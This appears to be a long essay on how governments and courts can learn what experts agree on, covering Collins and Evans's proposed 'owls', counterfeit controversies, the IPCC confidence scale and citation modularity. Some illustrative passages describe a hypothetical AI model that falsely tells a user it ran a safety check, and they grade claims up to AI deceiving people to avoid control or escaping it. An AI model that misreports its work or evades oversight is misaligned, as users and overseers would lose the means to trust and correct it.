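The main reply to Jasanoff and Wynne is that people can follow separate technical and political norms even when their work thoroughly mixes the two. Collins and Evans accept that political influences may reach every scientific conclusion, but they deny that scientists should therefore try to make every conclusion serve a political purpose. A football referee may support one of the teams and sometimes favour it without noticing, but it still matters whether he is trying to apply the rules.

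Evans also uses Wynne's own words to answer the objection. In the interview, Wynne said that democratic decisions should be "informed by science". Evans replies that this makes little sense if science and politics are a single activity, because an activity can't inform itself. The argument is somewhat too simple, since two things can be distinct in some places and inseparable in others. But it does show that Wynne needs some version of the distinction between science and politics.

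Wynne's criticism of the Commission also assumes that some questions really are scientific. He wanted member states to be able to refuse crops on scientific grounds, and he complained that the Commission had misclassified a question about soil and climate. A government in Austria's position could use the distinction between the phases to argue back. Evidence could show whether a crop does more harm among organic farms, so that question belongs in the technical phase whatever the Commission prefers.

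Wynne tells another story in the interview that fits Collins and Evans's account surprisingly well. In the early 1980s he worked at an institute in Austria where scientists from both sides of the Cold War studied shared problems. Its best-known study used large computer models to predict the world's energy needs, and concluded that the world should build a nuclear power station every two days for fifty years. Wynne and a colleague, Bill Keepin, found that the models contributed nothing to this result, which anyone could have worked out on a pocket calculator from the modellers' assumptions.

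The critique came at a bad time, because the Reagan administration wanted to close the institute. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who supported the energy study, was using it as his best evidence to persuade the White House to keep the institute. Brooks told Wynne that he would send the critique to other scientists, and that Wynne would be in serious trouble if they found a mistake. The scientists found no mistakes, and Brooks backed Wynne.

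Nearly everything about this case was political, including the institute, the study and the reasons for defending it. Yet when Brooks had to judge whether the critique was correct, he asked people who could check it and accepted their answer, although it hurt his cause. He acted as a reviewer in the technical phase even though he was lobbying in the political one. Jasanoff could fairly point out that the study circulated around the world and was very influential in the United States, although its models contributed nothing. Brooks's conduct shows that people can keep the norms of the two phases separate, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

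The two sides disagree less in practice than their language suggests. Wynne said that if he chaired a panel at the food authority, he would point out where its science contained political choices, so that the Commission had to defend them in public. Jasanoff and Simmet want governments to explain who produced the facts they rely on, which concerns those people were responding to, and what chance others had to challenge them. Both proposals go further than the minimal default position, since they apply even when a government follows its experts. Collins and Evans could adopt them without giving up the phases, and would probably be wise to, because an undetected political choice is least likely to be challenged when it falls within what is called the technical phase.

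### What the distinction still rules out

Given these concessions, the phases might seem to require nothing beyond honesty. An adviser who exaggerates the danger of an AI model to get a licensing law passed and a minister who invents a disagreement among experts to avoid such a law are both being dishonest, and we don't need a theory of phases to see that.

But an argument can be honest and still not belong in the technical phase. Imagine that a member of the licensing panel says openly, "The evidence that this model is dangerous is fairly strong, but I think we should call it weak, because licensing will hand the market to two companies." Her worry may be justified, but the technical phase excludes her argument because the companies' market share has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. She should make the same argument to ministers or in a newspaper, where it might well be decisive.

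The distinction also rules out some arguments by politicians. A minister may reject the panel's advice because licensing would slow economic growth, but he may not ask the panel to lower its estimate of the danger to make his decision look better.

Political opponents will be tempted to break these rules if they can object to a policy only by disputing its facts. Jasanoff and Simmet describe how a 1946 American law let businesses and other groups challenge government agencies in court, and how arguments about the proper role of the state then turned into endless fights over scientific claims. A government that wants an honest technical phase therefore needs a political phase in which people can say that they accept the evidence and still oppose the law.

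The distinction is least useful for finding political choices that nobody has noticed. The members of the licensing panel might compare each new model with a search engine simply because earlier studies did, without realising that they had made a choice. It should help that Collins and Evans ask scientists to take seriously the concerns of people outside their own field, because the people who lose by such choices often see them most easily. Austria's organic farmers, for example, might have lost by the assumption that Europe is one environment. A panel on AI licensing would benefit from showing its draft to the small developers and worried citizens who have most reason to look for its hidden assumptions.

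## The owls: a proposed body to report how far experts agree

In *Why Democracies Need Science*, Collins and Evans give the owls the job of telling ministers, by the end of the technical phase, what the relevant experts believe and how firmly they believe it.

### Who the owls are and what they report

People usually credit Richard Feynman with the joke that philosophy of science is as useful to scientists as ornithology is to birds. *Do Democracies Need KnOWLedge?* (Shields, 2020) describes how Collins and Evans turned the analogy into a set of characters. Scientists are eagles, scientific fundamentalists are hawks, and philosophers who make excuses for science are vultures. The members of the proposed body are owls. An owl can turn its head to look the opposite way, and Bushanska explains that the members should likewise be able to see research as both scientists and sociologists do.

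Most of the owls would be social scientists who study science and accept elective modernism. The rest would be natural scientists who have learned to think about their own profession sociologically. Collins and Evans want mainly sociologists because they regard the substance and strength of a consensus as a "social scientific fact" (a phrase from the book, quoted by Caudill). Sociologists are trained to find out what a group of people believes, while physicists are trained to answer questions such as whether gravitational waves exist.

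Working scientists can also be poor witnesses to what their colleagues think. Collins and Evans say that scientists champion their own work fiercely. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, add that some scientists care so much about the truth that they distrust consensus altogether, and that few really understand the social side of their profession. Others keep their university posts long after their colleagues stopped taking their ideas seriously, and a few corruptly misreport expert opinion.

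A government would ask the owls what the relevant experts agree on, how strongly they agree, and whether a dispute in the newspapers also exists among them. In the licensing example, ministers might ask whether users can remove a model's safeguards after its release. The owls might answer that nearly everyone who has worked on the problem thinks users can do this to models they download, but that specialists disagree about models that run only on a company's own computers.

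The owls are not allowed to say whether the government should pass the licensing law. Shalizi is fully persuaded that their advice would leave governments free to decide. The owls' report would also make the minimal default position easier to enforce. A minister who overrules the experts has to admit it, but he can soften the admission by describing their view in his own words. This is harder when the public can read an independent statement of the experts' view.

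### Judging agreement without judging the science

The proposal depends on the claim that judging whether a community agrees is different from judging whether it is right. Caudill and colleagues argue that a person needs a field's own techniques and language to decide what is true in it. Judging how far its members agree, they say, means judging human relationships, which are much the same in every field and in much of life outside science.

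Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, takes an example from Collins's history of gravitational-wave physics. In the 1960s Joseph Weber invented a detector made from a metal bar at room temperature. By the early 1990s his colleagues wanted to build LIGO, a much larger laser instrument that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Weber lobbied the US Congress against it, saying that his bars were already as sensitive as the largest planned laser detectors.

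Physicists rejected Weber's claims during the 1980s, mostly in conversation at conferences, and did not bother to publish their objections because nothing depended on it. Weber could point to a 1984 paper with new calculations of the bars' sensitivity and a 1989 paper reporting that two bars had picked up signals from a supernova. The only published refutation was a 1992 paper by the physicist Leonid Grischuk, who wrote it mainly for politicians because physicists already thought Weber was wrong. A congressional aide who read all three papers could easily have concluded that physicists were still arguing.

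Finding this out required knowing the physicists and what they said to each other, but not redoing Weber's calculations. But Caudill and colleagues accept that anyone who describes a field's beliefs must understand its science, and say that social judgement is enough only for someone choosing between two such descriptions. An owl who had spent years among physicists could do both jobs, while one new to the field would depend on informants, much as the minister does. The college would therefore need members with long experience of many different fields. Collins, for example, had been studying gravitational-wave physicists for about twenty years when Weber went to Congress.

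### Counterfeit controversies

Weber's campaign is one of Weinel's examples of a counterfeit controversy, a dispute that people keep alive in public after the relevant experts have in practice settled it. Some of these controversies are deliberate, and Weinel quotes a tobacco executive who wrote that "doubt is our product". Others may be sincere but can delay a decision just as long.

Weinel works out how to recognise them by imagining that he wakes up one morning convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps because people inhale fibres from the skin. He sends out a press release, reporters find heavy kiwi-eaters who have the disease, and worried citizens campaign for a ban. He thinks a government should ignore all this, and gives four tests that a real scientific controversy has to pass:

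- **Conceptual continuity:** the people making the claim must be trying to fit it into existing science as far as they can. Revolutionary ideas can pass. A book chapter blaming HIV on aliens, the CIA and the Illuminati cannot, although South Africa's health minister sent copies of it to every provincial health department in 2000.
- **Expertise:** whoever starts the controversy must have relevant expertise, from training, long contact with specialists or practical experience. Someone who had watched many kiwi workers die of lung cancer would be more credible than Weinel.
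- **Constitutive work:** an experiment, a set of systematic observations or some similar work must support the claim.
- **Explicit argument:** the relevant experts must still be arguing about the claim. It fails if they have already refuted it, or if they never thought it worth answering.

A controversy that fails any one of these is counterfeit, which means only that the government has no scientific argument to take into account for now. The claim may still be true, and Weinel allows that future research might link kiwi fruit to cancer.

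His main case is the South African dispute over AZT, a drug that treats HIV. In 1994 a clinical trial showed that giving women AZT during pregnancy and childbirth at least halved the risk that they would pass the virus to their babies. Other trials confirmed this, and regulators in many countries, including South Africa, approved the drug for this use. In late 1998 the South African government was about to open pilot sites in every province, but it shelved the plan, saying it would do better to spend the money teaching people how to avoid infection.

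A year later President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason. On 28 October 1999 he told the second chamber of parliament that a large scientific literature described AZT as dangerously toxic, and urged members to read it on the internet.

Weinel investigated how Mbeki had come to this view. Mbeki became interested in AZT through a manuscript by Anthony Brink, a lawyer who had taught himself about the drug and who told Weinel that he had written only about its risks. Mbeki also seems to have read a website run by people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Some months before the speech he briefly consulted a few scientists, but he kept in touch only with those who thought the drug too toxic to use. Weinel concludes that the controversy fails the test of expertise, because Mbeki had read papers without spending enough time among specialists to know which papers mattered.

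The fourth test seems to give a better reason. A president can notice a real dispute among pharmacologists without being a pharmacologist, and if they had been arguing about whether AZT did pregnant women more harm than good, Mbeki would have been right to tell parliament. But none of the scientific papers Brink used against giving AZT to pregnant women concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits. Weinel searched hard for a peer-reviewed paper that did and found one, published the month after Mbeki's speech. HIV researchers had rejected the claims of the people behind the website long before the speech, and by then ignored them.

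Weinel's criteria apply only to the technical phase. Caudill notes that Mbeki could have refused the drug because he disliked depending on foreign pharmaceutical companies, and South Africans could have argued about that as a political choice. The government's earlier argument about money was also political. But the dispute about safety continued until the courts intervened. The Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a national programme to prevent mothers from infecting their babies (Nattrass 2005, *AIDS Policy in Post-Apartheid South Africa*).

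The owls could have reported to parliament in 1999 that specialists were not having the argument Mbeki described. This might not have changed his mind, since his own country's drug regulator already disagreed with him. The report would probably have been more useful to his opponents, who could have cited it without having to explain the trials.

### The Consensus Rule

American courts face the same difficulty whenever two experts contradict each other before a jury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. Judges may consider, for example, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, and whether other scientists accept it.

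Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued in 2022 that neither judges nor jurors know enough to decide questions such as whether a drug causes a disease. Under his Consensus Rule, a court would instead ask whether the relevant scientific community believes that the drug causes the disease. If the community believes it, the jury must accept it. Cheng thinks ordinary jurors are competent to find out what the community believes. Where experts are divided, the jury would still have to decide, but he doubts that any legal system could do much better than a coin flip.

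Collins (2023), in *The Owls*, and Evans (2022), in a reply to Cheng also titled *The Consensus Rule*, both doubt that outsiders can recognise a consensus so easily. Evans likes the idea that courts should defer to the community of experts, but expects lawyers on each side to adapt by hiring a witness to describe the consensus. The two witnesses would disagree about what the consensus is, how strong it is and which experts it covers. Jurors would then have to choose between them based on things like a witness's tie, which is the kind of choice Cheng complains about.

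Evans says that he and Collins want the owls to be a separate institution for this reason. For the courts, he suggested the more modest step of having the judge hold a pretrial hearing to establish what the experts believe and then instruct the jury. Judges know no more science than jurors, but unlike most jurors, they hear many experts over their careers and can get better at telling mainstream views from fringe ones.

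Caudill and colleagues developed this hearing in their 2024 article. They list four elements of any judgement about consensus. The judge must decide who the relevant experts are, what they agree or disagree about, whether that agreement or disagreement is genuine, and whether people outside science have relevant experience. The witnesses must explain what the experts agree or disagree about in terms a lay person can follow.

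They then suggest seven factors for a judge to consider when witnesses disagree about the consensus:

1. Does the witness know the community well enough, either as a member or from fieldwork among its members?
2. What does the witness say about the opposing expert's testimony and standing in the field?
3. Has the witness properly identified the relevant community?
4. Did the witness measure agreement by a recognised method, such as an analysis of which papers cite which?
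5. Can the witness point to systematic reviews, consensus statements or reports from relevant organisations?
6. Is the supposed consensus a product of bias, money or politics?
7. Is the disagreement between the witnesses a counterfeit controversy?

The hearing can end in three ways. If a clearly defined field strongly agrees on a fact, the judge tells the jury to treat it as established. Caudill and colleagues give DNA identification as an example. Neither side could call a witness to dispute the science, though a lawyer could still argue that the laboratory had contaminated the sample.

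If the judge finds a consensus but also some dispute about its content or about which fields are relevant, the jury hears from each field, and the judge tells the jury how much weight each field deserves. Caudill and colleagues would treat fingerprints this way. Fingerprint examiners agree that their method is reliable, but the academics who study it agree that nobody has shown this. Evans thought a mixed result like this was perhaps the most likely. If the judge finds no meaningful consensus, the court goes back to the *Daubert* procedure, which at least keeps most fringe experts away from the jury.

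In 2022 Evans thought that nobody would need to cross-examine these witnesses, because any competent member of a community would report the same shared beliefs. By 2024 he and his co-authors expected the witnesses to attack each other's accounts, and insisted that any claim of consensus must be open to challenge. The later view is better, because Weber was a highly competent physicist and might have described the state of his field quite differently from everyone else in it.

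Their best evidence that judges can do this work comes from Finland, where the sociologist Jaakko Taipale studied eleven verdicts of the Helsinki district court about brain injuries. The judges could not assess the medicine, so they relied on what the experts said about each other's work and standing. But they kept meeting the same experts from the same field, whereas American federal judges hear cases on subjects as different as tyres and drugs. The study shows that judges can find grounds for choosing between experts, but Taipale warned that the view a court took to be dominant did not necessarily reflect the consensus among doctors outside it. Caudill and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether judges can discern a consensus and whether witnesses can describe one accurately.

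### How the owls differ from other advisers

Governments already have several kinds of scientific adviser, and the owls would do a different job from each of them.

| Adviser | Who does the work | Main question | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owls | Mainly social scientists who study science | What do the relevant experts believe, and how firmly? | A statement of the content and strength of the consensus |
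| Assessment panel | Specialists in the fields concerned | What does the evidence show? | An agreed review of the evidence |
| Chief scientific adviser | One senior scientist, with a supporting office | What do ministers need to know about the science now? | Continuing advice, often in private |
| Honest broker | A person or committee with a range of expertise | What could the government do? | A set of options and their likely effects |

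An assessment panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, partly creates the consensus it reports. Its authors negotiate until they have a text they can all accept, which may be more cautious than what most of them believe. The owls would take no part in these negotiations, and could tell a government whether the agreed text matched the views of the wider field.

A chief scientific adviser can answer a minister's question the same afternoon, which the owls probably could not. But no adviser is a specialist in everything. A chemist in the post who is asked about epidemics has to decide which epidemiologists to believe, and the owls' reports could help with that.

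In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described an honest broker as someone who widens or clarifies a government's choices and leaves the decision to the politicians. An issue advocate, by contrast, tries to narrow those choices to a favoured one. The owls would offer no options, and would be closer to another of Pielke's roles, the science arbiter, who answers factual questions when decision-makers ask them. Unlike an arbiter, though, the owls would not say whether a drug is safe, only whether pharmacologists think it is.

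In South Africa in 1999, an assessment panel would have reviewed the trials of AZT, and a chief scientific adviser might have gone to see Mbeki before he gave his speech. An honest broker might have compared AZT with education and other ways of preventing infection, and estimated what each would cost and how many babies it would protect. The owls would have reported only that the experts were not having the dispute he described. This is the narrowest contribution of the four, but Mbeki's speech depended on the claim that there was such a dispute.

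### Can the owls stay out of the science?

Shalizi is not convinced that anyone can cleanly separate judging a scientific debate from judging the science, though he adds that this may not matter much. The 2024 article gives him some support. Its authors say that deciding whether a claimed consensus is genuine requires asking whether current science supports it, which sounds like a scientific question. But they argue that the judge only has to decide which witness better describes the spread of opinion in the field.

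This reply works for Weber, because an observer could see that physicists had stopped arguing with him whether or not his calculations were right. It works less well when the consensus is suspect. Caudill and colleagues mention the worry that drug companies can pay for so much research that they create a consensus in their favour. An owl who interviewed doctors would find that they did agree. To say whether the money had misled them, the owl would have to ask what they would have concluded from better studies, which is a question about medicine.

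The owls could avoid this by reporting that the doctors agree and that industry paid for most of the studies, and leaving specialists to decide whether the studies are any good. The US National Academy often advises the government on scientific questions, and Shalizi suggests pairing each of its reports with one from the owls on the state of the debate. In such cases, ministers could then see both what the specialists made of the evidence and how many of their colleagues would agree.

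### Who belongs to the community?

The lawyer Nathan Schachtman predicts that Cheng's rule would lead to endless litigation over which expert community is relevant. If someone claims that a drug causes heart attacks, for example, the court would have to decide whether to ask cardiologists or epidemiologists. Caudill and colleagues answer that arguing about this would be no more endless than arguing about the science. That may be true, but it is a weak defence of a reform meant to make these arguments easier to settle.

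The choice of community can also decide the result. The legal scholars Simon Cole and Gary Edmond observe that a narrow definition of the community tends to help the side offering the disputed evidence, and a broad one the other side. Fingerprint examiners, for example, agree that fingerprint evidence is reliable, but that agreement disappears if the community also includes the academics who study their methods. The same could happen with AI if a government had to choose between people who build models and people who study their effects.

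Caudill and colleagues sometimes make this problem worse. The *Daubert* case was about whether the drug Bendectin could cause birth defects, and it involved epidemiologists, biostatisticians, chemists and doctors. According to the 2024 article, if the experts in any one of these fields agreed that it could, their consensus would be enough to instruct the jury, unless the other side showed that it was biased or fringe. But suppose the chemists agreed that the drug could be harmful because of its structure, while the epidemiologists agreed that it had harmed nobody. The jury would have to follow the chemists, even though the epidemiologists had studied the people who took the drug.

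Their treatment of fingerprints is better, because it reports what each field thinks and why the fields differ. The owls could do this routinely. Unlike a court, they don't have to reach a verdict, so they can tell a minister that two groups of specialists disagree and that each is fairly united. The owls would still have to decide which groups to mention, and should explain that choice in the report so that anyone left out can object.

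### Who checks the owls?

Shields thinks the owls are unsuited to the job. She questions their neutrality, points out that a consensus can be wrong, and finds it elitist to restrict membership to social scientists and natural scientists. Collins and Evans already accept that a consensus can be wrong, since the owls report only what experts believe. The objection to restricted membership is harder to answer. A Cumbrian sheep farmer could be a valuable informant for the owls but could not easily become an owl, so scientists would always decide how much the farmer's experience counted.

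Sociologists of science might also misjudge how far experts agree. Caudill and colleagues use shaken baby syndrome, a diagnosis of child abuse, as an example of a manufactured controversy. They say that defence lawyers have invented a shift in medical opinion, and that a judge should tell the jury to follow the accepted diagnosis. They rely mainly on one law review article that argues against the doubters, including dissenting Supreme Court justices. They may be right about what most paediatricians think, but they report no fieldwork among doctors. Under their own third factor, they would also have to ask whether paediatricians are the only relevant community.

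Weinel's criteria also need a harder test than he gave them. He applied them to Weber, AZT and the MMR vaccine scare, all of which had ended before he wrote, and argues that they would have worked at the time. The owls could test this by applying the criteria to current disputes, publishing the results, and checking ten years later how many of the disputes they judged counterfeit have been reopened by experts.

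The owls would be easier to check than most advisers in one respect, because the experts they describe could dispute their reports. If the owls reported that physicists had given up on a theory, the physicists could say that they had not. Cheng also suggests two safeguards for courts that governments could borrow. One is for researchers on opposite sides to write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. The other is for a third party to appoint two experts who report on the consensus separately. Two groups of owls could also report separately, and if their reports differed, the minister would know not to rely too heavily on either.

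## What a consensus is and how its strength is graded

The owls would tell ministers how firmly experts agree, but people use the word "consensus" for at least four different things:

- **Agreement:** most of the relevant experts believe the claim.
- **Strong evidence:** the studies support the claim well, whatever experts happen to think of it.
- **A signed text:** every author of a report will put their name to the claim.
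- **Knowledge-based consensus:** experts agree on the claim, and their agreement is itself a good reason to think it true.

Experts can agree for decades on a claim that the evidence doesn't support. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller (2013) describes how doctors agreed for about thirty years, from the mid-1950s, that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In 1984 Barry Marshall, who thought bacteria caused them, challenged his colleagues by infecting himself with the bacteria and then curing himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

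Experts can also all sign a text without agreeing on much. In 1956 leading American geneticists wrote a National Academy of Sciences report on the effects of atomic radiation. They disagreed widely about how much radiation was safe, but hid this in the report because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

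Collins and Evans want the owls to report what experts believe. Miller defines a consensus as a claim that a group's members have accepted as the group's position and will defend in public, even if some of them privately doubt it. This definition fits a report with many authors quite well, but if it is right, a minister cannot read such a report as a record of what each author thinks.

Neither definition requires unanimity. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95 per cent chance of believing a claim. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 believe it is below 1 per cent, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97 per cent. A few dissenters are therefore normal even when a claim is well established.

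### When agreement is evidence of truth

Miller wants to know when people who cannot judge a claim for themselves may believe it because experts agree on it. He answers that knowledge has to be the best explanation of the agreement. Experts might instead agree by luck, or because they share a bias, or because they have decided to present a united front. Three conditions together make these other explanations unlikely:

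- **Social calibration:** the experts mean the same thing by their terms and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and the experts are not ignoring any that seems to count against it.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree differ in such things as background, employer and financial interests.

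A consensus can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Miller's example of poor calibration is the document that the United Nations population conference in Cairo adopted in 1994. Governments could all accept terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" because each could read them in its own way. AI experts could easily do the same with "loss of control", which might mean that a model ignores an instruction to stop, or that nobody can ever switch AI off again.

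To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines that several kinds of studies all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that scientists agree. It then turns out that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The studies might still be right, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Similarly, agreement that a new AI model is safe would be worth more if it included researchers with no financial ties to the company that built the model.

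Miller later applied his conditions to Bendectin, the drug in the *Daubert* case. By the late 1980s scientists agreed that it did not cause birth defects, mainly because studies of women who had taken it did not show that it did. In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller argues that judges should not have relied on this agreement. Some evidence of other kinds suggested that the drug did cause birth defects, and the manufacturer had the money to promote research that suited it. The courts had also helped create the consensus by treating studies of humans as the best evidence.

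Miller concludes only that the agreement gave no extra reason to think Bendectin safe, not that the drug was dangerous. He still seems too strict. Animal tests predict more birth defects than humans suffer, so scientists had good grounds for trusting the human studies more and not letting the weaker animal evidence override them.

Like Caudill and colleagues, Miller distinguishes judging a consensus from judging the science, and he thinks judges and juries can apply his conditions. This is plausible for diversity, since an outsider can often find out who paid for a study, but less so for consilience, because an outsider may not know about some contrary evidence. The owls could report on experts' terms, employers and funding, and ask specialists whether the evidence fits together.

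### How far a claim reaches

Experts may also agree on one claim and disagree on another because the second relies on more assumptions. The sociologist Trevor Pinch used the term "externality" for how far a claim goes beyond the immediate observation, and so how much else a person must accept along with it. He developed the idea in a 1985 article on observation in physics, using the search for neutrinos from the Sun.

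Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything. From the late 1960s, the chemist Raymond Davis tried to detect them with a tank of about 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid, nearly a mile down a gold mine in South Dakota. Very occasionally, a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon. Davis periodically flushed the argon out with helium and put it in a counter, which recorded the atoms as they decayed.

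Davis could report that he had seen marks on a chart, that he had detected argon atoms, or that he had detected neutrinos from the Sun. Hardly anyone would dispute the first claim or find it interesting. To accept the argon claim, a physicist had to trust the counter. Accepting the neutrino claim also meant believing that Davis had flushed out nearly all the argon, that other sources had produced very little of it, and that theorists understood how neutrinos behave. A claim with more externality is more interesting, but critics can attack it in more places.

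Davis found only about a third as many neutrinos as theorists had predicted, and physicists spent decades looking for the mistake. One suggested that argon was getting trapped in the fluid and going uncounted. Physicists eventually learned that neutrinos change type on their way to Earth, and that Davis's tank could detect only one type. His count and the theorists' model of the Sun had both been about right. The mistake was the assumption that neutrinos don't change type, and Davis's argon count didn't depend on that assumption.

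Claims about AI also vary in externality. Suppose a model tells a user it has run a safety check, but the computer's log shows that it has not. Researchers could use this result to support each of the claims below, though each claim requires more assumptions than the one before.

| Claim | What else a person has to accept |
|---|---|
| This model deceived its user in this test. | The false statement was not an ordinary mistake. |
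| This model is prone to deceive users. | The test resembles normal use, and its wording did not cause the behaviour. |
| Models built in a similar way are also prone to it. | The cause is something the models share, such as a training method. |
| More capable models will deceive people to avoid their control. | Developers will not fix the problem, and the models will have goals that conflict with human control. |
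| AI will escape human control. | Safeguards will fail, and people will not be able to stop or contain the models afterwards. |

Anyone who doubts even the claim at the top can retreat further and say only that the message and the log do not match.

Agreement should fall from each claim to the next, because some people will reject each new assumption. Suppose 100 specialists accept that the model deceived its user, and a fifth of those remaining reject each further claim. Then 80 think the model is prone to deceive, 64 think similar models are too, 51 expect more capable models to use deception against human control, and 41 expect AI to escape that control. Most of the specialists reject the conclusion, even though four-fifths of those who accepted each claim also accepted the next.

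This holds only for people who reason from the test. Some researchers expect AI to escape human control for other reasons, such as the argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, and they might think the test was a poor one. The owls should therefore ask about each claim separately and find out what people base their answers on. Otherwise, a minister who hears only that "experts agree AI is deceptive" might assume they also agree about escape, or might hear that they are split about escape and wrongly start to doubt the test.

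### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a well-known method of grading claims by combining evidence and agreement. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains the method.

For each finding, the authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement as low, medium or high. They can then use the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams could give the same combination different levels.

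When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report and explain those two judgements without giving a level of confidence. If they can estimate a probability, they express it on a scale separate from confidence, on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent.

A panel on AI could grade the claims in the table this way. If several teams had repeated the test and published the full records, the panel might have high confidence that the model deceived its user. It might have medium confidence that similar models are prone to deception. For the claim that AI will escape human control, it might write only "limited evidence, low agreement", which a hurried reader could easily misread as meaning that escape is unlikely.

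Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to grade the cause and the effect separately when one finding depends on another, especially if the effect would be very serious. A panel might have little idea whether AI models will come to resist being switched off, but be fairly sure that people would struggle to regain control if highly capable models did. Separate grades would let a minister see which part is in doubt.

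The scale's main weakness is that a single level of confidence can hide the source of the doubt. "Medium confidence" could mean that the evidence is robust but experts disagree about it, or that experts mostly agree but have little evidence. A minister should ask what the experts disagree about in the first case, and should probably fund more research in the second. The full chapter is supposed to explain the reasoning, but ministers mostly read the summary, so it would help them if the summary always gave the separate judgements of evidence and agreement as well.

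Authors have also found the scale hard to use consistently. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) notes that critics had found it unevenly applied in the IPCC's fifth report and unclear about how its different kinds of language relate, and that the IPCC had still not updated it. Governments argue over it too, because they approve the summary sentence by sentence. O'Reilly, in *Uncertainty*, describes a 2021 meeting at which Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally". A scientist leading the report replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. The delegates kept the word and compromised on what the sentence said human influence had warmed.

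In AI, much of the evidence comes from preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and from reports that companies publish about their own models. A panel can read a preprint and judge it, but often cannot judge a company's test because it lacks the full records or the exact version of the model. Five companies might also report similar results because they all used the same public test, which would make the evidence look more independent than it is. The panel may not even know about tests that a company has run on unreleased models.

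### Measuring agreement from citations

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to measure agreement without relying on expert judgement, by looking at which papers cite which. They reasoned that researchers in a divided field mostly cite their own side, and that the sides merge as the dispute ends.

An analyst collects the papers on a question, usually by searching for keywords, and links each paper to the ones it cites. A computer program then divides the papers into groups so that most links fall inside a group. The analyst calculates modularity, or *Q*, which measures how separate the groups are, and repeats the calculation for later years. If *Q* falls and stays low, Shwed and Bearman infer that the field has reached a consensus.

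*Q* is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here *m* is the total number of links, *L<sub>c</sub>* is the number of links inside group *c*, and *d<sub>c</sub>* is the number of link ends in that group. A link inside the group therefore adds two to *d<sub>c</sub>*, and a link to another group adds one.

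Take a tiny field with ten links. One group of papers treats a risk from AI as serious and the other dismisses it. At first two links run between the groups, and each group has four links inside it. Each group therefore has 4 × 2 + 2 = 10 of the 20 link ends, and

$$Q = 2 \times \left[ \frac{4}{10} - \left( \frac{10}{20} \right)^2 \right] = 2 \times (0.4 - 0.25) = 0.3$$

A few years later four links run between the groups, and each has three inside it. Each group still has ten link ends, since 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, so

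$$Q = 2 \times \left[ \frac{3}{10} - \left( \frac{10}{20} \right)^2 \right] = 2 \times (0.3 - 0.25) = 0.1$$

In a real field, an analyst learns more from the change in *Q* than from its level. The program searches for the division with the highest *Q*, so it finds some groups even where none exist. *Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network* (2009) reports *Q* values between 0.18 and 0.25 for a large set of physics papers whose citations had been shuffled at random.

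The method has already been used on a question raised in the US Supreme Court. In 2013, when the Court was considering same-sex marriage, Justice Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether being raised by a same-sex couple harms children. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) analysed the citations and found that researchers had reached a consensus early in the century. *Q* would have been just as low if they had all agreed that children suffered, so someone still had to read the papers to learn that the consensus was "no differences".

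Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that researchers often cite a paper in order to attack it. In the ten-link example, the two extra links between the groups might come from papers that call the other side's work nonsense. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that their critics had misunderstood what the groups are for, and that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would bring back the expert judgement their method was meant to avoid. That is a real drawback, but the owls could accept it because their job is to use judgement about experts. They could read a sample of the citations between groups to see whether the two sides were agreeing or fighting.

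*Q* can also change without anyone changing their mind. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that it rose in HIV/AIDS research between 1988 and 2008, which could reflect specialisation as easily as disagreement. Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, used a slightly different network, which links two papers when a third cites both. They found that *Q* fell in the mid-1980s when superstring theory, an attempt to unify physics, drew together work from several older fields. In another new field, the study of networks whose links join three or more things at once, about four-fifths of the fall around 2020 depended on a single review article. A review can cite both sides of a dispute without resolving it, so a large international report on AI might lower *Q* just because it cites the literature thoroughly.

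AI researchers work in fairly separate groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety, which is largely about keeping capable models under control, and on AI ethics, which is largely about present harms such as unfair treatment. It found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same group. But researchers can work separately because they study different things, and one who studies bias in hiring software may have no view on whether a model deceived someone in a test.

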